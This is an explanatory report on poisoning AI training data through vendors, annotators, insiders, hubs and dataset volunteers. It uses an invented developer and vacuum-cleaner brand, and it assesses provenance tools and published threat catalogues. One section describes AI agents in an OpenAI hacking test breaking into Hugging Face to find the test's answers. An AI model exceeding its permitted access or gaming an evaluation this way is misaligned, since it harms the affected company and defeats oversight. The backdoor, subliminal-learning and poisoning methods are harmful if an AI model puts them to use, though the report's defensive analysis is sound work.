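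An outsider who plants reviews on the open web has to get each one collected by a crawler and past several filters. Developers download a packaged dataset whole and may filter it lightly because its publisher has already cleaned it. But the dataset has a name, a publisher and usually a version number, so developers can decide whom to trust and compare one version with the last, which is hardly possible with a thousand anonymous comments.

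Upstream suppliers also owe their users less than a data vendor does. Pellard's vendor knows who its customers are, and a contract can require it to report a break-in. The publisher of a free dataset has usually promised nothing and may have no list of downloaders to warn. An attacker who wants to influence only Pellard would still do better to target the vendor, because a change upstream reaches every user, and any of them might notice it.

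Developers can depend on upstream suppliers they have never heard of, as Mercor's customers depended on LiteLLM. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a workshop white paper by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports that 78% of participants had only limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The survey for the workshop had 18 respondents, so the figure probably represents 14 people. They came from government, finance, transport and defence as well as technology companies.

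### Uploads and account names on a hub

A hub stores models and datasets and lets anyone download them. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, each model or dataset has its own repository, a folder that keeps every earlier version of its files.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) assumes that an attacker on a hub needs only a valid account and the skill to build a malicious file, which they can publish as if it were a genuine model. The study covers files that run hidden code when opened. This is ordinary malware, and a scanner or a safer file format can stop much of it. Neither would help against a backdoor in the model's weights, which needs no code, or against poisoned data, such as thirty extra conversations about a vacuum cleaner added to a dataset.

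A malicious imitation works only if developers mistake it for the original. Plexal and GCSCC describe a 2022 case in which attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, imitating a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. An attacker with the real publisher's login doesn't need an imitation, because they can upload malicious files under the original name.

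Such logins can be easy to find. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face for passwords and keys. The search found 221,303 that still worked, in 6,003 datasets, including some that could be used to push code into widely installed software. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, makes tools for finding such secrets, so it benefits from an alarming total, though it gave Hugging Face the results before publishing them. Anyone who finds a key with write access can alter other files that people download.

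Attackers can also take over abandoned account names, much as they can buy expired domains. A developer's script usually requests a package by the publisher's account name and the package's title. If the publisher closes the account and the hub lets an attacker register the same name, the attacker can put a different file at the old address, and the script would keep running without an error.

Pellard can avoid this by asking for an exact version. Each saved version of a repository has its own hash, and a script that includes the hash gets either that version or an error message. This also protects Pellard from a later change by someone with a stolen login. It doesn't help if the version Pellard chose was already bad.

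*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) examined this and other safeguards on Hugging Face, including verification of organisations, limits on who can edit a repository, and model cards, in which publishers describe their own models. It found that the safeguards were incomplete or not widely adopted, and that model information could be missing or inaccurate because publishers report it themselves. Hugging Face may have improved since 2023. But even a perfect verification badge would only identify the publisher, and a publisher paid by the Norvane maker could omit the payment from the model card.

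### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

An intruder in the hub's own systems could tamper with many publishers' packages at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the agents were active from 9 to 13 July, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

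The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026); Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, which summarises OpenAI's August report; and a blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's later findings.

| Material | What the agents reached | Alterations found |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted apps) | Public already | No evidence of tampering, according to Hugging Face |
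| Internal datasets | A limited set, according to Hugging Face | These accounts mention none |
| Customers' datasets | Five, whose names and files suggested a link to the test, according to the blog post | The blog post mentions none |
| Credentials | Logins for cloud systems, private networks, code repositories and staff messaging, according to Metz and Stone | Not applicable |
| Source code | Downloaded from Hugging Face's cloud systems, according to Metz and Stone | No unauthorised change reached published software, according to the blog post |
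| Internal databases | One, according to the blog post | No writes from the machines that Hugging Face examined, according to the blog post |

The blog post also says that the agents obtained write permissions, whereas nobody has publicly established whether the intruders in the Mercor case had write access. Hugging Face looked for changes and reported none. That is better evidence than no report, but it covers only the machines and logs that the company examined.

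The agents' goal also makes poisoning unlikely, because changing a public dataset would not help them get the answers to a test. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation. On the public evidence, the intrusion was therefore a confidentiality breach, like the one at Mercor.

Some developers can check this without relying on Hugging Face. The agents entered its main systems on 11 July, according to the blog post. If Pellard downloaded a dataset in June and kept the hash, it can download the same version again and compare the hashes. A developer who first downloaded it in August has no earlier copy, but the publisher may still have the original files and could publish their hashes.

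### Base models that carry a backdoor

Pellard can search a downloaded dataset for the word "Norvane". It has no comparable way to search a downloaded model.

Some planted behaviours seem much more likely than others to survive the buyer's own training. In the experiments on poisoned web text, clean fine-tuning nearly erased a brand preference, but a command to run an attacker's program, triggered by a company's folder path, survived all the later training.

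Both studies tested poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, so the amount of poison doesn't explain the difference in their results. The command study counted one obedient answer in 32 tries as a success, and this lenient measure may explain part of the difference.

The buyer's own data may matter too. Clean conversations about shopping often mention brands, and each honest mention counteracts a planted preference. Hardly any clean conversation contains a particular company's folder path, so later training doesn't correct the model's response to that path. If this is right, Pellard's fine-tuning would do most to remove a preference for the Norvane when some of the purchased conversations discussed it honestly, and would do least against a trigger that nobody at Pellard had thought of. No experiment described here tests this directly.

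Safety training doesn't reliably remove the effects of poisoning either. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that three of its four attacks measurably persisted through both fine-tuning and preference training when the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. A careful buyer should therefore allow for the possibility that an inherited backdoor will survive.

An upstream attack can succeed even if the backdoor rarely survives fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 companies fine-tune the same poisoned base model and the backdoor survives in 5% of the results. The attacker gets 20 working backdoors from poisoning one model. But the attacker can't choose which 20, so this approach suits someone who will accept any victims better than someone with a specific target, such as Pellard.

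Pellard could check for an inherited preference by fine-tuning a second base model, from an unrelated maker, on the same conversations. If only one of the two assistants favours the Norvane, its base model is the likely source. This test roughly doubles the cost of fine-tuning. It works for preferences that show up in answers to ordinary questions, such as which vacuum cleaner to buy, but not for a backdoor whose trigger Pellard doesn't know.

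### Training data that another model wrote

Developers can also have a model write their training data, which is much cheaper than paying experts to write it. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. Data vendors may also use a model to write the data, with or without telling their customers. Some of Scale AI's contributors pasted in chatbot output when they were supposed to write their own text.

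If somebody has poisoned the teacher to favour the Norvane, the conversations it generates may praise the machine openly. Pellard could find that praise by counting product mentions, as it does with a human vendor. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can also pass on a preference through data that doesn't mention it, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses their procedure, with these settings:

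1. The researchers give a model an instruction such as "You love cats". This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to do something unrelated, usually to continue a list of numbers. A typical answer might be "845, 778, 982".
3. They filter the answers to remove any visible reference to cats.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the teacher's answers. This copy is the student.
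5. They put 50 open questions to the student, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and count how often it names the cat.

Subliminal learning has occurred if the student is more likely to give the teacher's answer than it was before:

P(student says "cat" after training) > P(student says "cat" before training)

Sometimes a student model learns more than the answers it is trained on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training only on numbers. It says Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Later work extended the finding to Google's Gemma.

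Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and the student shared a base model, probably because models with the same base store information in the same way. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers then makes it more like the teacher in general, including in its animal preferences. A student from another model family stores information differently, so the same training wouldn't pass on the teacher's other traits.

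*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed eleven versions of a small model, Pythia-160M, through pretraining and tested at each stage how well a liking for dogs passed from teacher to student in lists of numbers. Transfer improved as the teacher's choice of first number became less varied. The teacher may pass on the preference partly through how often it picks each number. Someone reading the lists would not notice this, but a defender with an untouched copy of the teacher could compare its number frequencies with those in the lists.

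A student doesn't always learn its teacher's exact trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers instructions such as "My favorite color is emerald" and found that students often became more likely to name the teacher's trait or a related one. For Pellard, a test that asks only about the Norvane could therefore miss a student that has come to prefer the maker's other products, though this is an extrapolation because the study didn't test vacuum cleaner brands.

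Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. If that is right, a developer who retrains all the parameters may be safe. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also used LoRA to train its student models, so its experiments can't show whether the effect occurs without LoRA. The results for OpenAI's models can't show this either, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how it fine-tunes them for customers.

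Subliminal learning looks like a difficult way to attack Pellard. The attacker would have to control the teacher and know or guess which base model Pellard uses, though guessing may be easy if most small developers use the same few. In the 2026 procedure, the student also trains only on the teacher's answers, whereas Pellard would mix generated conversations with human ones and then add preference data. Pellard can prevent most such attacks by choosing a teacher from a different family than its base model and by requiring its vendor to name any model that helped write a delivery. It would still have to look for open praise, which can influence any student.

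A vendor could also pass on a preference by accident if the chatbot it uses to generate data tends to favour one brand. The customer would get the same bad advice as if the vendor had poisoned the data.

### The parties that Atlas trusts

Pellard wants to know where each package came from and what happened to it on the way. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system for recording this across companies. The framework comes from Intel Labs and is unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS.

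In Spoczynski and colleagues' threat model, three kinds of party might cheat: producers of artefacts such as datasets and models, hubs that distribute them, and service providers that rent out systems for cleaning data and training models. An artefact is any file that goes into making a model or comes out of it. The researchers trust the people who use the finished models, the verifiers who check the records, and the transparency service that signs and stores those records. The adversary aims to produce a tampered artefact and get the trusted service to put a legitimate signature on it.

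A service provider might poison a dataset while preparing it for training. A hub might send a dataset with another file's signature. A producer might leave out one of the sources it used. Spoczynski and colleagues also consider collusion, such as a hub supplying a corrupted dataset to a provider that has agreed to accept it.

Atlas records the hash of every file that enters or leaves a processing step. It runs the step in a protected part of the computer's processor, which limits interference from the machine's owner, and signs a record of what ran. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow a finished model back to its datasets. The records go into an append-only log, which arranges their hashes in a tree by combining them in pairs, then combining the results, until one hash remains. Altering any entry changes this top hash. A verifier needs only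 about 20 hashes to confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular one.

Before a step accepts a file, Atlas checks that the expected party signed it and that its hash matches that of the known good version (the "golden value"). It then checks that the earlier steps ran as expected and traces the file's history as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype while fine-tuning two language models, and it added less than 8% to the training time. They analysed how the design should stop each threat, but did not test it with attacks. They also assume that the organisations involved manage their keys properly. The credential thefts in the LiteLLM and Hugging Face cases are a reason to doubt that every publisher on a hub does.

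A component inventory, which manufacturers call a bill of materials, is simpler. It lists the datasets, models and software that went into a product, with their versions. When someone discovers that a dataset is bad, a developer with an inventory can quickly find every model that trained on it, but the inventory does not by itself keep bad data out. It also depends on accurate and complete information. Atlas collects this information automatically, which makes omissions harder, but a producer can still leave out a source by mixing it in before the first monitored step.

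### A valid signature on poisoned data

Tillmoor is an invented volunteer group that publishes a free dataset of shop conversations. Release 3 has 38,000 of them. For release 4, volunteers add 2,000 more, and one volunteer, whom the maker of the Norvane vacuum cleaner is paying, contributes 300 that praise the product. Tillmoor's editors see nothing wrong. They hash the new release, sign it and upload it to a hub.

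Pellard downloads release 4 and runs every check.

| Check | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Pellard has the same file that Tillmoor released | Match |
| Signature | Someone with Tillmoor's private key approved the file | Valid |
| Signed history | Release 4 consists of release 3 and 2,000 additions, which Tillmoor's usual script combined | Complete |
| Component inventory | Pellard's assistant trained on release 4 | Correct entry |

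All four results are accurate, but the dataset is poisoned. Tillmoor registered the golden value after the volunteer had poisoned the dataset, so the value is the hash of the poisoned release. Spoczynski and colleagues name this outcome as the adversary's goal. If Pellard removed the 300 conversations, its cleaner copy would fail the hash check.

As with a vendor's signed delivery, the checks would have caught only someone without the private key who replaced the file after Tillmoor signed it. Pellard has to judge for itself whether to trust Tillmoor's process.

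The signed history can also make the poison easier to find. Suppose 0.2% of honest conversations praise the Norvane, so release 3 contains 76 examples. The 2,000 additions contain about 303, 300 from the volunteer and about three honest ones.

| Where Pellard counts | Conversations that praise the Norvane | Compared with the honest rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 in release 4 | 379, or 0.95% | Almost 5 times |
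| The 2,000 additions alone | About 303, or 15% | About 75 times |

An excess of almost five times might look like the result of a product's popularity, but one of 75 times would be hard to miss. If Tillmoor also records who submitted each conversation, the count points to one person. Pellard benefits only if it already has release 3, or can download it, and compares the two releases before training. The comparison also works less well if a patient attacker adds ten conversations to each of thirty releases.

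Once Pellard finds the problem, it can use its inventory to identify the models it has to retrain. The other companies that downloaded release 4 may never hear about the problem, because Tillmoor doesn't know who they are.

### The completed card

The card covers the paid volunteer, since hashes and signatures can already stop most attackers who tamper with a package after its release.

| Field | Upstream supplier |
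|---|---|
| Actor | A volunteer at Tillmoor whom the Norvane's maker pays to promote it |
| Access | New conversations for the next release, as a trusted contributor; they reach Pellard because it chooses to download that release |
| Knowledge | What Tillmoor's conversations look like and how its editors review them; nothing about Pellard or its model |
| Cost | A payment and the time to write 300 conversations, the same for one downloader as for hundreds |
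| Steps | The volunteer submits the conversations among honest ones; Tillmoor signs and publishes the release; Pellard checks the signature and trains on the data; if the preference takes hold, the assistant steers shoppers to a worse vacuum cleaner |
| Trace | The difference between releases 3 and 4; Tillmoor's record of who submitted each conversation, if it keeps one |
| Control | Pellard stays on a fixed release and, before it moves to a new one, counts product mentions in the additions alone |

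## What published threat catalogues show and miss about vendors and labelling

Security agencies and industry groups publish threat catalogues, which list known attacks or risks, often with countermeasures. A manager might reasonably ask why nobody looked the attacks up there instead of putting effort into writing Pellard's five cards. A small developer is likely to start from a catalogue, and if it leaves out annotators, the developer's contract with its labelling platform may leave them out too.

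Looking up each card in each catalogue is a simple way to check coverage. All five attacks aim to produce praise for the Norvane, so differences in coverage should come from who carries out the attack and how.

### What each catalogue is organised around

MITRE's ATLAS (not Intel's Atlas) sorts attacks by technique, meaning a method such as buying a domain or using a stolen login. It groups techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's immediate goals. Each technique has a maturity rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Realized means that someone has used the method in a real attack. The entries discussed here are from release 2026.07.

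OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes two of the catalogues. One ranks the ten most serious risks to applications that use language models. Poisoning was fourth in the 2025 edition, listed as *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. A new edition replaced it in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) says it draws on thousands of real incidents. Poisoning is now fifth, behind supply chain risks, going by the order in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A company policy that cites "LLM04" without a year now refers to a different risk. The comparison below uses the 2025 wording.

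OWASP's other catalogue, the AI Exchange, is much longer and groups threats by when they occur. Its chapter on training data is *Development-time threats*.

Governments wrote the other two documents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published joint guidance on data security ("the data guidance") in May 2025. It is organised partly by the source of the data, with separate entries for curated lists of web addresses, sites such as Wikipedia that publish snapshots, and text that crawlers collect. The guidance on AI supply chains ("the supply-chain guidance") is from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies in seven other countries, and was last updated in March 2026. It covers each component of a system in turn: data, models, software, hardware and third-party services.

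Two catalogues mentioned earlier classify attackers differently. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attackers by what they can control, and "part of the training data" fits all five cards equally well. Google's primer separates direct poisoning of the stored dataset from indirect poisoning of its sources. That puts the bribed engineer in one group and the domain buyer, the intruder at the vendor and the paid volunteer in the other. Pellard would still have to work out that, of the three routes in the second group, it has a contract covering only the one through the vendor.

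### The five cards against the five catalogues

In the table, an actor counts as named if the text identifies the attacker's position, such as supplier or employee. Access counts as described if the text explains what someone in that position could change. A real example has to be an attack, not a researcher's test. ATLAS doesn't appear in the last column because its technique entries contain no controls.

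| Abuse case | Actor named | Access described | Real example | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker buys a lapsed domain | ATLAS, data guidance | Both in detail; AI Exchange in passing | None; ATLAS rates it Demonstrated | Hash checks in the data guidance and AI Exchange |
| Bribed engineer edits stored conversations | One sentence each in the AI Exchange and data guidance | AI Exchange | None | Access limits, logs and signed revisions, between the same two |
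| Intruder edits a vendor's undelivered work | AI Exchange, both government documents and, as someone to vet, the 2025 LLM list | AI Exchange; ATLAS for the stolen login | Leaks only, in the supply-chain guidance | Vetting, certificates and audits, among the same four |
| Group of annotators flips labels | ATLAS names the labelling service but no annotator | ATLAS | None specific to labelling; ATLAS rates the wider entry Realized | Only general ones, such as data-quality checks |
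| Paid volunteer poisons a free dataset | AI Exchange and data guidance, as a supplier or curator | ATLAS, AI Exchange, data guidance | Malware in shared models, in the supply-chain guidance | Testing and inventories; hashes and signatures come too late |

The lapsed domain is the only case where a single catalogue covers the actor, their access and a suitable control. The catalogues cover annotators least well.

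### One experiment behind most of the web entries

Four of the five catalogues cover poisoning through websites that the attacker has taken over or edited, but they mostly repeat a paper by Carlini and colleagues, so they are weaker evidence than four independent warnings would be. The data guidance takes its prices from that paper, the AI Exchange cites it, and the 2025 LLM list links to a talk by Carlini. ATLAS describes the same purchase of expired domains from published lists.

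The Australian Signals Directorate goes further, reporting in one case study that "adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". It attributes this to joint reporting on AI data security, probably the data guidance of May 2025. If so, the claim is stronger than its source, which warns that attackers use data poisoning but describes no incidents, and whose section on web-scale datasets rests on research from 2023. The case study adds that other research from 2025 found several victims, but it doesn't identify them or explain how anyone reached their data, so Pellard can't tell from it whether to worry about crawlers or vendors.

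The references to the 2025 LLM list include a better-known real case, the ATLAS case study of Tay. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, until users taught it to post abuse. The users were outsiders, so this was an external attack, but they only needed to talk to the chatbot. They were more like a customer who rates Pellard's answers than someone who buys a domain.

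The example closest to the Norvane is a hypothetical one in the AI Exchange, where an attacker games a recommendation system by "creating fake accounts to enter positive reviews for products". This fits a shop that trains on its own customers' reviews. But Pellard scrapes its reviews from other sites, so the Norvane's maker would also have to get fake reviews past the crawler and the filters.

### Labelling as a service, a processing step and a quality problem

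ATLAS entry AML.T0010.002, "Data", is the most explicit about labelling. It says that private datasets often require outside labelling services, and that an adversary can poison such a dataset by "modifying the labels being generated by the labeling service". The more general poisoning entry, AML.T0020, also mentions altered annotations and manipulated feedback, which would cover preference data.

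The wording of the ATLAS entry leaves open who modifies the labels. An annotator could deliberately mislabel her own pairs, the platform's operator could alter the whole batch, or an intruder could change labels without either of them knowing. Pellard would need vote limits to guard against the annotator, a second platform for comparison to guard against the operator, and better login security at the platform to guard against the intruder. Someone who read only the ATLAS entry would know to worry about the labels but not which of these defences to ask for.

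MITRE gives a single Realized rating to the whole "Data" entry, which also covers corrupted public datasets and ordinary malware hidden in data files. Any one of these could justify the rating, so it isn't evidence that someone has attacked a labelling service.

The data guidance treats labelling as a routine task, listing it with analysing and sanitising among the things developers should do carefully to data. The agencies do recommend signing the datasets used for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that uses preference data, and giving user feedback the same protection as other training data. A signature would prove that Pellard had received exactly the labels the platform sent, but those labels would include the dishonest votes from the 32 accounts.

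The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance puts inaccurate labelling under "low-quality or biased data". The guidance lists the reference numbers of matching attacks in the NIST taxonomy for risks to data and models, and the entry for this risk is "None (not an intentional attack)". The next heading is data poisoning, defined as malicious changes to data, which would in principle include changes made by a bribed annotator. But an engineer at Pellard who searches the document for labelling will find the heading about mistakes.

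A check for mistakes may miss an attack. The 80 flipped labels in the earlier example were far fewer than the honest errors Pellard already tolerated, so a quality reviewer would see a normal overall error rate and look no further.

Google's primer, by contrast, counts accidental mislabelling as poisoning. This at least groups careless and dishonest labels together, so a reader looking for one will find the other. But they need different remedies, because collecting more votes per pair helps with honest errors, while a colluding group that can choose its items will cast more votes too.

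The AI Exchange treats labelling as part of the supply chain. It illustrates the need for provenance records with a fine-tuned model whose base model came from another company. That company reports using data from two sources, one of which was "labeled by vendor B". If Pellard kept a similar record for its own preference data and later learned that a labelling platform had a problem, it could find the affected batch and have someone else relabel it, but the record wouldn't identify 32 accounts among the hundreds on the platform.

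### Careless vendors and dishonest ones

The catalogues cover data vendors more than annotators, mostly as companies that attackers might breach. The supply-chain guidance opens its section on third-party services with a question about "a third party's poor cyber hygiene". It lists the provider's own suppliers, a cyber incident, and resources shared among customers as weaknesses. The first two fit Mercor's experience with LiteLLM quite well, as does the advice to make suppliers report incidents, to monitor them after signing the contract, and to secure audit rights.

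A vendor can have good hygiene and still cheat. The guidance comes closest to addressing this in its advice to consider who owns a supplier, because "control and influence can affect performance or bias and may change over time". In early 2025, that advice would have given a Scale AI customer a reason to put a change-of-ownership clause in its contract before Meta bought a stake in Scale. Pellard could use the same advice to ask whether its vendor also writes advertisements for the Norvane's maker, though the guidance doesn't mention a vendor's other clients.

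The AI Exchange better separates intruders at a supplier from malicious suppliers. It lists "changing the data while at the supplier" as one way to poison a model, which an intruder could do, and lists a malicious supplier as a separate example. It also suggests that supplier records include which people or groups had access to a dataset at any time. This is very close to the list of people with write access that Pellard needs for its cards. Few vendors are likely to volunteer such a list, so Pellard would have to ask for it before signing.

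The data guidance's main safeguard is certification by the vendor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners urge buyers to consider requiring a formal statement from dataset providers that their systems are "free from known compromised data". An honest vendor with an intruder it hasn't noticed can sign this truthfully, because the statement covers only known compromises. The statement is more useful after an attack is discovered, because if the vendor had already found the altered conversations when it signed, Pellard has written proof that it lied.

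The 2025 LLM list has the shortest advice, "Vet data vendors rigorously", and doesn't explain what to look for. None of its attack scenarios involves a vendor. In the closest one, a competitor creates false documents for training. The list doesn't mention labelling. The ATLAS entry names labelling services and public datasets, but not companies that sell finished data. Neither describes a case like Pellard's purchased conversations.

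The catalogues' intended audiences are part of the explanation. The LLM list is for people who build applications, many of whom use someone else's model and never commission labelling. The data guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and government agencies. Companies that run large labelling projects are a much smaller audience, and several have their own security teams.

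The way a catalogue is organised can also make vendors and labelling easy to miss. A list of data sources has an obvious place for Wikipedia but not for preference labels, which a developer adds to answers it already has. A list of components separates "data" from "third-party services", although a data vendor belongs to both. Someone at Pellard who reads only the data section will find hash checks and sanitisation but may miss the audit rights several pages later.

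### The insider's two sentences

The AI Exchange lists the places where an attacker could change data, then adds that several of the attacks are "very much possible if executed by an insider attacker". The data guidance has one sentence about securing data against insiders from the moment it arrives. Neither describes what someone in a particular job could do, so neither would show Pellard that the person who writes the filters can skew a dataset without editing any of its text.

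ATLAS has a different problem, which is that two of its most relevant entries don't fit the bribed engineer. According to its poisoning entry, adversaries may poison data directly "after gaining access to a training pipeline", but the engineer's access came with the job. The "Valid Accounts" entry covers adversaries who obtain the credentials of existing accounts, which may allow write access to AI files. That would include an outsider using the engineer's password, but not the engineer logging in as usual.

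The supply-chain guidance reasonably has no entry for insiders, since it is about suppliers. But the AI Exchange argues that an AI supply chain can include the developer's own departments, because one team may produce the data that another trains on. Pellard's data engineers would then be suppliers to its training team, which could treat their files like any other delivery by checking who signed them, comparing them with the last version and counting the product mentions. This would put an acceptance check after the bribed engineer's edit instead of before it.

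Some of the recommended controls would work better against a less careful insider. The AI Exchange recommends screening staff and watching for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. But screening can't detect a bribe offered two years later, and an engineer whose job is to edit conversations can make malicious changes during office hours. Its advice to separate the data-engineering and training environments is more promising. If the training environment is secure, Pellard can test the data there for changes that someone made earlier, whether at the vendor or on its own data team.

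### Whether technique lists merge people, and actor lists miss techniques

ATLAS groups attacks by technique, and its general poisoning entry covers all five archetypes, including the vendor, the annotator and the insider, who all alter training data. The more specific "Data" entry covers the labelling service and the public dataset, and could be read to include the vendor, but not the insider. Neither entry includes a way to tell apart the attackers it covers.

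There are good reasons to cover different kinds of attacker in a single entry. Investigators often use a catalogue to describe a past attack, and they may not know who did it. After the Mercor breach, outsiders could say that someone had published a tampered package and had stolen credentials long before anyone could say who held the stolen data. An entry that required them to specify the attacker would have been hard to use in the meantime. Separate entries for six techniques and five attacker archetypes would also give up to 30 entries, many with nearly the same text.

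Actor-based lists, such as Pellard's cards, have the opposite weakness. The table below shows where the methods in three ATLAS entries, two about accounts and one called a "rug pull", appear across the archetypes. In ATLAS, a rug pull means publishing a sound software package, waiting until enough people use it and then releasing a malicious version. Applying the term to people who earn trust before they cheat is an analogy that isn't in ATLAS.

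| Technique | External attacker | Insider | Vendor | Labelling platform | Upstream supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use an existing account that belongs to someone else | Logs in with an engineer's stolen password | Not needed | Edits files with a stolen login | Rents a verified worker's account | Hijacks a publisher's account |
| Open new accounts | Posts reviews under invented names | Not needed | Signs up a false expert | Runs many accounts for one group | Uploads an imitation package |
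| Earn trust first, then cheat | Builds up an honest reviewing history | Does good work for months | Delivers clean batches first | Rates other pairs honestly | Contributes to earlier releases |

The cards cover each type of stolen login separately, so Pellard might plan a separate response for the vendor, the hub and its own storage. The top row shows that one requirement, a physical security key for every account that can change data, would help in three of the five columns. This requirement wouldn't stop rented accounts, because their owners hand over whatever the login requires.

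The bottom row is more worrying. Many organisations check newcomers closely and relax once someone has a good record, which helps every attacker in that row. None of the five cards makes this shared advantage obvious, because each covers only one kind of attacker. Pellard could keep checking a small random share of everyone's work, however long they have been there.

Duddu and colleagues' eight roles have a similar problem in principle, although their tuple also records an attack's objective. A data provider and a model provider can both plant a backdoor, and a reader who looks up only one of them may miss that the same test would help against both.

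### Controls that assume a different attack

A matching control in the table may still be weak. Several general defences against poisoning appear in more than one catalogue, but the Norvane cards suggest that some of them were designed for attackers who are easier to detect.

The data guidance recommends adding clean examples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones, as long as the poisoned ones are few. The AI Exchange lists a control with the same purpose. If the bribed engineer has put 30 bad conversations into a fine-tuning set of 3,000, adding 3,000 clean ones would cut the poisoned share from 1% to 0.5%. Whether this weakens the attack depends on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. In the gibberish experiment, which came out after the data guidance, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The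 poisoned documents were few, as the guidance requires, but the extra clean text still didn't help. That experiment tested a backdoor during pretraining. A brand preference may be easier to correct, provided the new conversations discuss the Norvane honestly; 3,000 more about late parcels probably wouldn't help much.

Another popular control is an ensemble, a group of models that a developer trains on different data and compares. In the AI Exchange's version, the developer splits the training set at random, and a model whose answers differ from the others may have learned from poisoned data. Suppose Pellard splits its 3,000 conversations into five random parts. The 30 bad ones will spread out too, with about six in each part. The chance that a particular part contains none is:

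(4/5)^30 ≈ 0.1%

All five models would therefore be trained on about the same proportion of praise, so none would stand out. OWASP acknowledges that the method works less well as the number of poisoned samples grows.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes ensembles more broadly, as combinations of different datasets, subsets and models, which allows a better design. If Pellard buys 600 conversations from each of five vendors and trains one model on each vendor's work, a dishonest vendor's 30 conversations make up 5% of one model's data and none of the others'. That model should favour the Norvane more than the others do. Six hundred conversations may be too few to train a good assistant, but Pellard needs these models only for the comparison.

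Random splitting could still help even if nobody detects the attack. If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, dividing 250 among five models leaves about 50 in each, and the gibberish attack failed with 100. The split might therefore prevent the backdoor, although each model would have learned from only a fifth of the text and Pellard would have to run all five.

For finished models, the agencies' data guidance treats an abrupt, dramatic change as more likely to be an attack and a slow change as more likely to be data drift, which is the gradual change in the questions and facts a system meets after launch. If a retrained assistant suddenly recommended the Norvane twice as often, that would suggest an attack under this rule, but Pellard would see the change only if it tracked recommendations by product. The volunteer who adds ten conversations to each of thirty releases would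 cause a slow rise, which could also happen if the vacuum cleaner were becoming more popular.

The AI Exchange makes a related assumption when it divides poisoning into two kinds. Targeted attacks, including backdoors, are triggered by unusual inputs that testers rarely try. Sabotage gives unwanted results for regular inputs, so OWASP considers it relatively easy to detect. The Norvane attack is sabotage by this definition, because a customer's question about vacuum cleaners is a regular input for Pellard. It is still hard to detect, because testers who saw the assistant's answer would have no reason to think it was wrong.

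### Using the catalogues together

Publishers can fairly object that the catalogues are meant to be used together. The supply-chain guidance refers readers to NIST, ATLAS and OWASP. The data guidance cites the AI Exchange, and both cite a report on data supply chains by ETSI, the European standards body. The 2026 LLM list links to NIST and ATLAS, and in September 2026 OWASP published a crosswalk, which matches entries in different frameworks. On this view, it is unreasonable to criticise ATLAS for lacking controls in its technique entries, or the supply-chain guidance for leaving out insiders, because another catalogue covers what is missing.

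The table partly supports this. Together, the five documents describe the actor, the access and a control Pellard can use for both the external attacker and the intruder at the vendor. For the engineer, they provide most of the controls, but Pellard has to work out itself what each job allows.

Labelling is a harder test because the result depends on where the reader looks. An engineer who looks up inaccurate labelling in the supply-chain guidance finds "None" in the field for NIST attacks and no link to follow. The document's introduction links the guidance as a whole to ATLAS's entry on supply chain compromise, and the entry on labelling services is directly below that one. But most people go straight to the relevant risk in a reference document, so they won't find the labelling entry.

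A crosswalk can match ATLAS's altered labels to OWASP's data poisoning, but neither entry covers colluding accounts. Combining catalogues also adds little new evidence, because many of the web-poisoning entries come from the same paper.

For a developer like Pellard, the order in which it works probably matters more than which catalogue it chooses. It can start with its own list of everyone with write access, including people at its suppliers. For each person, ATLAS is a good source of attack methods the card's author may not have thought of. The AI Exchange has the widest choice of controls, and the two government documents contain wording that Pellard can adapt for contracts.

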